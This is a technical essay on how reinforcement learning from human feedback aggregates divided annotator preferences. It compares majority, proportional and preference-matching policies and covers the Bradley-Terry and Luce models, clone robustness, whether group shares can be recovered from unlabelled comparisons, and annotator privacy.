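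Kraiczy and colleagues tested their method on simulations of 310 people who had discussed the 2024 US campus protests, and on simulated users of a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. It met the guarantee more often than the two rival methods for every list length from three to ten, though less often on longer lists. The tests measured how well the lists represented the simulations, which may differ greatly from the real people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites earlier findings that prompted models distort the spread of opinion. Its own system did better, predicting answers to held-out questions with 12% less error than a demographic statistical model.

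Kraiczy and colleagues leave open how to turn the selected replies into a final answer. Even if the selected replies are proportional, the final answer might give most of its space to one view.

### Requests with room for only one answer

Some requests leave no room for several views. A user may want a one-word answer, or a moderation system may have to decide whether to remove a comment. Sorensen and colleagues concede that Overton pluralism needs long replies.

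In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced *jury learning* for tasks like moderation. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a comment. The developer specifies which groups should sit on a jury and in what proportions, for example by giving more seats to people who are often targets of online abuse. The jurors' predicted judgements determine the verdict. In a study, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

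If a jury mirrored the 100 annotators and voted on each pair of responses about car-free streets, it would choose B. If the developer gave more than half the seats to C's supporters, perhaps because many of them cannot walk far, the jury would choose C. Users and critics can examine and dispute a stated mix of jurors more easily than a mix that depends on who happened to take the annotation job. But the developer still has to decide how to combine the jurors' votes.

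A developer with a calibrated set of reward models must also choose between majority and proportional aggregation. Halpern, Liu and colleagues note that such models could also act as a jury and vote on the output. If the reward models' rankings match the annotators' own, a weighted vote on each pair reproduces the majority policy, while drawing one model at random reproduces the proportional policy.

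## Whether ranking models justify sampling in proportion

The Bradley-Terry formula and its extension, the Plackett-Luce model, turn a reward model's scores into the rates at which people choose each response. Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, propose training the policy to answer at those rates, a target they call *preference matching*. This is the same as the proportional policy when there are two responses, but usually differs from it when there are more. Neither formula gives a reason for a language model to answer at the rates at which people choose.

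### From sensations to rankings

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of how people compare two items, for example to judge which of two weights is heavier. Each item has a fixed score, and the strength of the impression it makes on a given occasion is that score plus random noise, which Thurstone assumed to be normally distributed. The person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression.

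Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two usually fit data almost equally well. It also collects more than a dozen arguments that lead to the Bradley-Terry formula, including some from psychology, sudden-death play-offs and the playground game of conkers.

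One of these arguments starts from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Let T be a full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(y chosen from S) = P(y chosen from T) / sum over z in S of P(z chosen from T)

Removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so someone who picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% must pick B 60% of the time and C 40% when A is unavailable.

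The axiom implies that each response has a positive weight and wins in proportion to it. Writing the weight as exp(r(y)) gives the probability that people choose y from all the responses:

P(y) = exp(r(y)) / sum over y′ of exp(r(y′))

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The statistician Robin Plackett extended the idea to complete rankings in 1975. First place follows the formula above, second place follows the same formula among the responses that remain, and so on:

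P(y₁, y₂, …, y_k) = product over i of exp(r(y_i)) / [exp(r(y_i)) + … + exp(r(y_k))]

In the car-free example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, so the weights are 1, 1.5 and 1. B comes first with probability 1.5/3.5, or 43%. A and C then have equal chances of coming second, so the ranking B, C, A has a 21% probability.

*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that Luce's formula also fits Thurstone's model if the noise follows a lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, or double-exponential, distribution. In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott showed that no other distribution gives Luce's probabilities when there are three or more options and the noise for each is independent and has the same shape.

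### One wavering person or many settled people

The noise in these models can describe variation in one person's choices, so the same annotator might choose A today and B tomorrow. If all 100 annotators shared the fitted scores, each would find B the best response on average but still pick A from the three 29% of the time. The 29% would then reflect close calls and passing moods, rather than 29 people who favour A.

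The same formula can describe a population of people with fixed tastes. Here the noise takes one value per person and represents how that person's taste differs from the average. Each person always makes the same choice, and 29% is the share of people whose favourite is A.

Asking the same people twice can distinguish these two situations, which give the same probabilities in a single round of comparisons. The ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time. Someone who picked one response of each pair 80% of the time would have the same rate of agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), whereas someone with fixed tastes would agree every time. Ten people are too few to show how much annotators waver in general, but real data probably contain both kinds of variation.

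A choice probability can be read as the share of people who prefer an option only if each person's tastes are fixed. Even then, the model describes what people choose, and a developer needs a further premise to conclude that a policy should reproduce those probabilities. Suppose people who lift two weights call the lighter one heavier 30% of the time. Thurstone's model could describe this well, but nobody would want a scale that made the same mistake as often. If the 30% were instead a minority of people with a settled view about car-free streets, there would be a case for giving their answer in 30% of conversations. That case would rest on something like Saunders's claim that people deserve equal chances of deciding, and it would be just as strong if their choices followed some other formula.

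Xiao and colleagues accept part of this. They ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. The Plackett-Luce formula doesn't identify those prompts, so the developer must identify them.

Some of the annotators' wavering may also be worth copying. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence uses. A model that always picks the slightly more popular synonym will overuse it, and the paper cites evidence that words typical of ChatGPT have become far more common in academic papers. This is a good reason to preserve variety in wording, but it does not justify telling some users that the city should keep current access just because annotators occasionally picked that answer by mistake.

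### Deriving the preference-matching penalty

Suppose a developer does want the Plackett-Luce rates. Xiao and colleagues worked out which training objective produces them. Take one prompt with k possible responses. Write π_i for the policy's probability of giving response i, r_i for its reward, and R for an unknown function that adds a bonus or penalty depending on that probability. The developer maximises

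sum over i of π_i · ( r_i + R(π_i) )

while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that constraint. At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each π_i is zero:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) + λ = 0

The target is π_i = exp(r_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights, so r_i = log π_i + log Z. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

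The same function R must work whatever the rewards are, so the equation has to hold for every π between 0 and 1. Differentiating it removes the constant:

π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π · R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects which policy is best. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's total, and so does C₂/π, which adds C₂ for each response once multiplied by π. That leaves −log π, whose average over the policy's responses is the *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The developer should therefore maximise reward plus entropy.

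This is a special case of standard training. With a uniform reference model, each response has a reference probability of 1/k, and the KL divergence is

sum over i of π_i · log( π_i / (1/k) ) = log k − entropy

Since log k is a constant, subtracting this divergence with β = 1 amounts to adding the entropy. On the car-free question, preference matching therefore gives A 29% of the time, B 43% and C 29%, as standard training does with an even reference model and β = 1.

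The entropy must have a weight of exactly 1, because Bradley-Terry scores are measured in log-odds. Standard training with a smaller β sharpens the policy, and *Diverse Preference Learning* points out that common settings raise population preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. The paper traces this to β doing two jobs, since it sets both the influence of the reference model and the sharpness of the policy. Splitting the KL divergence into two parts separates the jobs. If a is the weight on entropy and b the weight on agreement with the reference model, the best policy is proportional to

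π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a)

Standard training sets both a and b to β. Preference matching sets a = 1 and b = 0, which removes the reference model.

### What the experiments measured

Removing the reference model is harmless when there are only three possible responses, but not with free text. OPT-1.3B, one of the small models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words and fragments of words). The number of possible 100-token responses therefore has about 470 digits, and nearly all of those responses are gibberish. An entropy bonus favours spreading probability over all possible responses. To outweigh the gibberish, sensible text would need rewards hundreds of points higher, whereas a lead of 5 points already means winning more than 99% of comparisons.

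The trained OPT model produced unreadable text. Its *perplexity*, which measures how hard each next token is to predict, was 2,344, as if the model were choosing evenly among 2,344 tokens at each step. With standard training, it was about 7. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

Xiao and colleagues therefore tested a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus to responses that the reference model gives a probability of at least α and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. This restores fluent text, but also the reference model's influence over the responses it seldom gives, which may be the ones a minority favours. The experiments set α between 0.1 and 0.5. Whole paragraphs almost never have probabilities that high, so these values make sense only for single tokens, but the proof of matching concerns whole responses.

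To measure success, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and those the reward model implied. The divergence is zero when the two agree. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, it fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57, a 29% reduction. The best reported reduction on OPT-1.3B was 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68.

These results show that the policy moved closer to its reward model, but not that it moved closer to people, because no test compared its answers with the annotators' preference shares. Entropy also fell on Llama-2-7B, from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version concentrates the policy on responses above the threshold. Average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, which makes it harder to attribute the changes to preferences.

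Later work supports their decision to bring the reference model back. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, replacing the KL penalty with a length-adjusted entropy bonus. At a learning rate where KL training worked well, all three models began to exploit errors in the reward model at every bonus strength tested. Lower learning rates stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the middle one still did no better than before training.

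Even in the stable runs of the smallest model, setting the entropy bonus to zero worked about as well as keeping it. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be chance. They tested a method closely related to preference matching, not its conditional version, but the experiment shows that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a reference model when the policy generates its own training text.

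SimPO, a popular method that trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a reference model, has the same mathematical form as reward plus entropy, with two practical adjustments. In the same paper, Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO can still work because its fixed data and required margin between good and bad responses partly serve the same purpose as a reference model.

Loss of variety remains a problem in current training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) calls it possibly one of the central challenges in scaling up later stages of training. The paper attributes part of the loss to variance that builds up over long runs and degrades the target distribution itself. The proof by Xiao and colleagues does not rule out this loss because it assumes that training reaches the best policy.

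### Why a preference game cannot match the rates

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model through a game instead of a reward model. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff for this game can, in general, make the model sample responses in proportion to annotators' preferences.

They assume that the payoff for giving response i against response j is a smooth function f of the ratio of their target probabilities. This is reasonable because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of people who prefer i to j also depends only on that ratio. When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the number of responses, n, which for a language model is enormous and unknown.

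The proof has three steps:

1. If the target policy π is the game's only solution, it must earn the same expected payoff against every response the opponent could give. Otherwise there would be room for a second solution.

2. Now move a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. The payoffs against any two other responses must remain equal. This forces f(x) + x · f′(x) to be constant, so f(x) = C₂/x + C₃.

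3. With this f, the expected payoff against response j is C₃ + (C + (n − 1)C₂ − C₃) · π_j. It is the same for every j only if the bracket is zero, which requires C₃ = C + (n − 1)C₂.

The last equation contains n, which the assumptions rule out. Setting C₂ to zero removes n but makes all payoffs equal, so every policy is a solution.

Payoffs that depend on n, the number of responses, can achieve preference matching. One choice sets the payoff to −π_j/π_i when the responses differ and n − 1 when they are the same. A developer could use it with three responses, but adding a fourth would change the payoffs. The theorem also leaves some room for other designs. Shi and colleagues say payoffs that are continuous but not smooth, and games with a penalty for leaving the reference model, remain open questions. They also note that preference matching has no settled definition when people's choices do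 not fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Why the rates differ from first-choice shares

The choices in the car-free example do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the formula, the odds of B against C equal the odds of B against A multiplied by the odds of A against C, a condition that Hamilton and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. The odds of B against A are 55 to 45 and those of A against C are 45 to 55, so the annotators should split evenly between B and C, but 65 prefer B.

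| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| First-choice shares | 45% | 20% | 35% |

Preference matching outputs B most often, although the fewest people rank B first. It outputs A and C equally often, although ten more people rank A first than C. It therefore differs from both the majority policy and the proportional one.

Luce's axiom fails here because the population is mixed. If C were removed, the axiom would require its 35 supporters to split between A and B in the ratio of first choices, 45 to 20. About 24 would go to A and 11 to B, so A would win by 69 to 31. But all 35 actually prefer B to A, so B would win by 55 to 45.

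No annotator has behaved oddly. Each has a fixed ranking, which is an extreme case of Luce's model with very unequal weights. The axiom fails when the developer pools people whose weights differ, because knowing that someone favours C then tells us which of the other two they prefer. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that it tells us nothing. The rankings it predicts from the fitted rewards look quite unlike the real ones:

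| Ranking | Annotators who hold it | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 | 17% |
| A, C, B | 0 | 11% |
| B, A, C | 0 | 21% |
| B, C, A | 20 | 21% |
| C, A, B | 0 | 11% |
| C, B, A | 35 | 17% |

The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent for each response. The shape of the noise has little effect, since using Thurstone's normal curve instead would raise B's rate only from 43% to about 44%.

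According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions but expected it to fail when people first sort the options into categories. People may do this with the car-free question, first deciding whether to expand the streets at all and only then considering exemptions.

A developer could get the first-choice shares by showing annotators all three responses at once and fitting the scores to their favourites. Three scores can be set to match any three shares, so preference matching would then give 45%, 20% and 35%. However, the same scores would wrongly predict that annotators prefer A to B by 69 to 31. A developer also couldn't do this for all of a language model's possible responses, because nobody can read them all.

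A ranking model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give the wrong shares. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Annotators then split evenly on every comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits exactly with three equal scores. Preference matching would produce each response a third of the time, including B, which nobody ranks first.

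### Paraphrases and the red bus

Adding a paraphrase of B to the original example changes how often the model gives each answer, even though nobody has changed their mind about car-free streets. Every annotator ranks the two versions of B next to each other, and the annotators split evenly over which is better worded. Refitting the Bradley-Terry model and then applying preference matching gives the two versions a combined share of about 60%, A 21% and C 19%. The case for exemptions therefore appears in about 60% of answers instead of 43%, and with ten versions of B it would appear in about 88%. A also moves ahead of C, because A loses to each version of B by less than C does.

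The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener who chooses a Debussy recording over either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5, and who is indifferent between the Beethoven recordings. Luce's axiom implies that, offered all three, the listener picks Debussy only 3/7 of the time, so adding a second recording of the same symphony makes Beethoven the more likely choice.

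In economists' usual example, a commuter takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. Adding an identical blue bus should not make the commuter drive less, but the axiom implies that each of the three options will be chosen a third of the time. The objection applies to individuals whose preferences vary as well as to populations with mixed preferences, because a mood that makes someone like the red bus will also make them like the blue one.

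Duplicating every option equally would not change the choice rates, a property Yellott used in his 1977 argument for Luce's formula. But language models rarely produce the same number of versions of each answer. A model may phrase a common answer in hundreds of ways and a rare one in two or three. Random dictatorship avoids the problem of uneven duplication, since the versions of B would share B's 20%.

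Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, changed the reward-fitting step to handle near-duplicate responses. They call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the other rewards. Standard fitting fails this test, so their alternative gives each response a weight equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. It then weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Near-duplicates have small weights because they share a region of the space.

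In one example, three points at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth point next to the third cuts the third point's weight to 0.025 and gives the new point 0.395. The other two weights change slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

The method also worked in a small artificial test. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average reward, but after near-duplicates were added to the data, those that focused on art did. Under the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built the data to expose the problem, and they say the test does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

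Robust rewards are not enough for preference matching. Suppose A and C each have a similarity weight of one third in the car-free example, and the two versions of B have one sixth each. The weighted fit recovers the original rewards of 0 for A, 0.41 for both versions of B and 0 for C. But the Plackett-Luce formula still counts both versions of B in full, giving the four responses weights of 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so B's position gets 60% as before. To bring it back to 43%, the developer would have to use the similarity weights in the policy as well, for instance as the reference probabilities. This would restore the original preference-matching rates but not the first-choice shares.

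The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used a standard text-embedding model to turn each description of Paris into a list of numbers, then measured ordinary distance between the lists. They also chose the boundaries of the space, though other boundaries gave similar results. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to such choices, so the developer must decide when two responses count as close instead of having to find duplicates.

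On contested questions, that decision can be political. Exemptions for disabled residents and exemptions for delivery vans might count as two wordings of B or as two different policies, and the choice affects how much weight each receives. The guarantee also assumes that people's rewards change gradually with distance, but adding "not" can reverse a position while leaving most of the text unchanged. The weights measure only how the responses are spread in the chosen space. In the example of the square, the middle corner gets 0.25 and its neighbours 0.375 before anyone has expressed a preference.

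## Whether group shares can be recovered from unlabelled comparisons

To build a proportional policy, a developer must know how many annotators rank each response first. Most developers have only *unlabelled feedback*, a record of comparisons that does not show who made each one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that preference datasets typically leave out annotator identifiers, so one person can contribute as little as a single choice between two responses. With three or more responses, such choices do not determine the first-choice shares, however many the developer collects.

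### Two populations with the same pairwise table

On the car-free question, 55 of the 100 annotators prefer B to A, 55 prefer C to A and 65 prefer B to C. A different set of 100 rankings gives exactly the same results.

| Ranking | Original profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45 | 35 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 35 | 25 |
| **First-choice shares (A/B/C)** | **45/20/35** | **35/30/35** |

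A proportional policy would answer B 20% of the time for the first population and 30% of the time for the second. A method that uses only pairwise rates has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same policy, which is wrong for at least one of the populations.

The tables match because opposite rankings cancel out. Someone who ranks the responses A, B, C and someone who ranks them C, B, A together add one vote to each side of every comparison. Two people who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B do the same. The second profile replaces ten of the first pair of annotators with ten of the second, which moves ten first choices from A to B without changing any pairwise count.

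Other swaps change the shares much more. A's share could be anything from 10% to 45%, B's from 20% to 55%, and C's from 0% to 35%. If 55 annotators ranked the responses B, C, A, 35 ranked them A, C, B and 10 ranked them A, B, C, the pairwise table would again be the same, but nobody would rank C first. A developer with only the table can't tell whether C is the favourite of a third of the population or of no one.

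Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of profiles to prove that no method based on pairwise rates can reproduce random dictatorship. In one profile, a third of the people favour the second response, and in the other nobody does. Both profiles give the same table of pairwise rates, so collecting more comparisons makes the table more accurate but doesn't help tell the profiles apart.

The majority policy has a practical advantage because the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery depend only on the pairwise table. When there are only two responses, the table also gives each response's first-choice share, which is the share of people who prefer it.

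### A policy with a guaranteed minimum

The table still limits what the shares can be, and Kim and colleagues build a policy from those limits. Write w_i for the first-choice share of response i, which the developer cannot see, and u_i for its worst pairwise result, which the developer can:

u_i = the smallest share of annotators who prefer i to any one rival

Everyone who ranks i first also prefers it to each rival, so those people are part of i's vote in every comparison, including its worst. Therefore w_i ≤ u_i. The policy then gives each response a probability in proportion to its limit:

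π(i) = u_i / (sum of all the u's)

Since u_i is at least w_i, each response's frequency is at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the u's. On the car-free question, the worst results are 45% for A, 55% for B and 35% for C. These add up to 135%, so every group gets at least 1/1.35, or 74%, of its share.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pairwise result | 45% | 55% | 35% |
| Probability under the policy | 33% | 41% | 26% |
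| Fraction of its share, original profile | 74% | 204% | 74% |
| Fraction of its share, second profile | 95% | 136% | 74% |

No other method could guarantee every group more than 74% of its share from this table. Each response's share reaches its upper limit in some population that fits the data, so a policy with a higher guarantee would have to give A more than 33% of the time, B more than 41% and C more than 26%, which adds up to more than 100%.

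The guarantee is only a minimum, and in the original profile the policy answers B twice as often as a proportional policy would. The guarantee is also based only on first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A's supporters are counted as getting 74% of their share because the policy answers A 33% of the time, whether the other answers are B, their second choice, or C, their last.

The guarantee can be much weaker when there are more responses. Suppose there are M responses and every comparison is a tie. Whatever policy a method returns, at least one response gets a probability of 1/M or less. That response might be the first choice of half the annotators and the last choice of the other half, because every comparison ties when each ranking is matched by its reverse. Its supporters would then get at most 2/M of their share (1/M divided by 1/2). No method that uses only pairwise rates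 can guarantee more than this for every population. The limit is 67% for 3 responses, 10% for 20, and 2% for 100.

The policy of Kim and colleagues never does worse than 2/M. Two responses' shares of the vote against each other add up to 1, so their worst results cannot add up to more than 1, and the worst results of all M responses cannot add up to more than M/2. Real preferences are usually less evenly balanced than the worst case. In the researchers' test on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the worst results averaged 19%, which implies a guarantee of about 26%. Before training anything, a developer can use the comparisons to calculate how good the approximation is guaranteed to be.

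Near-duplicate responses are a more serious problem for text. Suppose B has two wordings and annotators split evenly over which is better. Each wording's worst result is 50%, so the policy gives the two together 56% of the time, A 25% and C 19%. The guarantee for A's and C's supporters falls from 74% to 56%, and with ten wordings of B it falls to 17%. A developer would first have to sort responses into distinct positions, and it is hard to decide whether two kinds of exemption are one position or two.

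### What a forced choice leaves out

Even with two responses, the vote share shows how many annotators prefer each one only if every annotator has a settled preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) identifies which explanations of a split vote a developer can tell apart, assuming that annotators with no preference pick at random when the form requires a choice.

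The 65–35 vote for B over C could come from people with settled favourites, from people who waver, or from 30 people who always choose B and 70 who have no preference, half of whom happen to pick B. Unlabelled choices look the same in all three cases, but two additions to the data would tell the cases apart.

| Possible population | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
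|---|---|---|---|
| 65 always choose B, 35 always choose C | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All 100 choose B 65% of the time | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| 30 always choose B, 70 have no preference | 45.5% | 35% | 70% |

The difference between the first two columns of percentages measures lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if a choice of B counts as +1 and a choice of C as −1, this difference is always half the variance, across people, of each person's average choice over many repetitions. Repeated questions therefore measure lasting disagreement, and a "no preference" option measures how many people do not mind, so identifying both requires both kinds of data.

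The theorem treats a person's two answers as independent once their underlying preference is fixed. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would make a momentary choice look like a stable preference, so the question should be asked again only after a delay. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on artificial data built to match the theory.

Repetition also requires a lot of data. Their bounds imply that about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 ordinary choices are enough to estimate the variance to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, for one pair of responses. The bounds are conservative, and a few hundred of each would usually be enough. Even that is far too many to collect for every prompt, so a developer would have to collect them for a small sample of prompts and assume that the others are similar.

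### Asking each annotator for a little more

With three responses, one extra question per person is enough to find the first-choice shares. If the same annotators compare A with B and A with C, 45 of them choose A both times in the original profile and 35 do in the second. Other annotators can compare B with A and B with C to find B's share. The developer needs to know that the two answers came from the same person, but not who that person was.

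It is simpler still to show annotators all three responses and ask for their favourite. This gives the shares directly, without the developer having to link any answers. Combined with the pairwise table, it also gives the full profile. For instance, everyone who prefers A to B either ranks A first or holds the ranking C, A, B. The number who hold that ranking is therefore 45 minus the number who pick A as their favourite. This difference is 0 in the original profile and 10 in the second.

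With four responses, people's choices from every set of three do not, in general, determine the share who would pick each response from all four. A language model has far more than four possible responses, so researchers who want to recover the distribution of preferences have to assume some pattern connecting people's choices across responses and prompts.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) make one such assumption in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that differ between people, as in Park and colleagues' personalised reward models. Here the features, such as relevance and style, are known in advance, and people choose with the usual logistic noise.

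Suppose the only feature is how far a response would expand car-free streets, with A at 1, B at 0 and C at −1. In one population, half the people give this feature a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. In another, everyone gives it a weight of 0. The two halves of the first population cancel out, so both populations split 50–50 on every pair, and single comparisons from different people cannot tell them apart, however many are collected.

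When people choose from all three, the divided population chooses A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%, while the indifferent one chooses each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to show that one best-of-three choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights. The result requires infinitely many people and enough variation in the features of the responses they see.

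Ge and colleagues also use weighted sums, but their features are the numbers a language model uses to represent a response. In their main model, people always choose the response they value more, and everyone's list of weights has the same overall size. The developer chooses the comparisons and can always find two responses whose features differ in any direction needed.

Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to estimate the population's average weights, and so to find the response with the highest average value, but not to find out how much people differ. Two comparisons per person are enough to determine the entire distribution of weights, so in principle the developer could calculate the first-choice shares for any set of responses. The number of people needed to estimate a particular summary of the distribution, such as how widely the weights vary, grows only polynomially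 with the number of features and the required accuracy.

A single *graded* comparison, which also records whether a preference is strong, works as well as two ordinary ones. This may be the easiest improvement to make, because many annotators already record that strength and developers would only have to keep it.

Decision times could be even easier to collect, since software can record them without asking annotators anything. Halpern and colleagues cite recent work by Federico Echenique and others on using the time people take to choose as evidence of how strongly they prefer a response. With long texts, though, a slow answer may only mean that someone read carefully.

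A third approach does not need known features. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's scores for a set of responses follow a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution has an average score for each response and a table of variances and correlations, which captures patterns such as whether people who like A also tend to like B. The researchers prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit any given set of pairwise rates. For example, if all the averages are equal, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

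If preferences follow a normal distribution, best-of-three choices identify its averages and correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale that affect no choice. With n alternatives, the number of trios the developer needs to ask about grows roughly with n², rather than n³. However, a normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits poorly when people form two separate camps with few in between, which is when the choice between majority and proportional aggregation matters most.

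All three approaches fill in missing information by generalising from one set of answers to another. This is very efficient if someone's weights on questions about parks and parking predict their view of car-free streets, but otherwise the estimated shares will be wrong even though the theorems are correct. A developer can check by asking a new sample of people to choose between A, B and C, and comparing the result with the model's estimate. I would trust the estimates only on subjects where they had passed this check.

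### Training directly on the comparisons

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines what this can achieve when people are divided into types with different reward functions. The target is the policy that maximises average reward across types, minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. This policy differs from both the majority and the proportional policy, but finding it also requires information that unlabelled comparisons lack.

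Suppose a quarter of annotators would gain 10 units of reward from response y instead of z, and the rest would lose 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group nearly always chooses y and the second chooses it a third of the time, so the vote splits 50–50. This is the same result as if everyone were indifferent, even though the average gain from y is about 2 units. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, unlabelled comparisons are not enough to determine even which response has the higher average reward. Ge and colleagues can recover averages from single comparisons only because their model fixes the overall size of everyone's weights and lets the developer ask for comparisons in every direction.

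With pairs of answers from the same annotator, the developer can estimate how much the reward difference varies between people and adjust direct preference optimisation for it. The adjustment is approximate, so the trained policy gets closer to the target but may not reach it.

With one label from every type on every pair, an exact method exists. Each type's odds of choosing y over z are exp(r_u(y) − r_u(z)), where r_u is that type's reward function. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

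P(all types choose y) / P(all types choose z) = exp( sum over types u of [r_u(y) − r_u(z)] )

The sum is the average reward difference multiplied by the number of types, which is what the developer wants to know. A training loss based on this equation uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

A developer cannot improve on this by adding pairs with any disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types and Bradley-Terry choices, every loss that reliably leads to the best policy must discard all such pairs. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

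The waste is greatest where people disagree most. If four types each choose y 90% of the time, all four agree about 66% of the time. If two types choose y 90% of the time and the other two choose z 90% of the time, all four agree only 1.6% of the time, and each agreement requires two types to choose against their usual preference.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three artificial types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the method raised the trained policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not reflect what is lost by discarding data. For real annotators, they suggest training a reward model for each type and relabelling the comparisons with the average of the models' scores. This uses all the data, but the developer must know which type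 each annotator belongs to and train several models. The theorem concerns average reward, so it leaves open whether a direct method could learn first-choice shares.

### Public datasets and the cost to privacy

Some public datasets record who gave each answer. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries to a survey of each person's background and views. But participants started their own conversations, so few of them judged the same responses. A developer can use PRISM to see how one person's choices relate to each other, but cannot simply count how many participants favour each answer on car-free streets.

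Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, is closer to what a proportional policy requires. It contains nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, with a code for each annotator. People chose among four responses, and many of them answered some of the same prompts. Even so, if ten people answer a prompt, an estimate of a 35% share will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Google's DICES dataset, from 2023, also has a code for each rater and judgments from many people on each conversation, but it contains safety ratings instead of choices between responses.

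Replacing names with codes gives annotators limited protection. Someone who knows an annotator's country, age and occupation may be able to pick out their record, and the prompts they wrote can contain further clues. That person could then see every answer linked to the record, including answers about religion, sex or politics. Annotators who fear this may also answer less honestly, which would damage the data that the identifiers were meant to improve.

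Group shares can be estimated without publishing long records of each annotator's answers. Best-of-three choices require no link between answers, and the two-comparison method of Ge and colleagues requires linking only two. A developer could give each pair of answers a new random code, so that nobody could assemble a longer record from the published data. For a fixed list of responses, the developer could publish only the number of people who chose each one.

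The strongest fairness complaint against a majority policy is that the same people lose on question after question, and checking this requires longer records. A developer could keep those records private and let outside researchers run approved analyses on them. Outsiders would then depend on the developer for access, but annotators would not have to publish their opinions on every contested subject to show that a model keeps leaving them out.

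## When disagreement is error and when it is a conflict of preferences

Even with complete records of who chose what, a developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether annotators disagree because some are mistaken or because they want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a response that recommends one dose of a medicine, and 40 prefer a response that recommends another. At least one group is wrong, and the model should give the correct dose every time. If 60 annotators want more car-free streets and 40 do not, there may be no mistake to correct, and the 40 can reasonably ask why the model never gives their answer.

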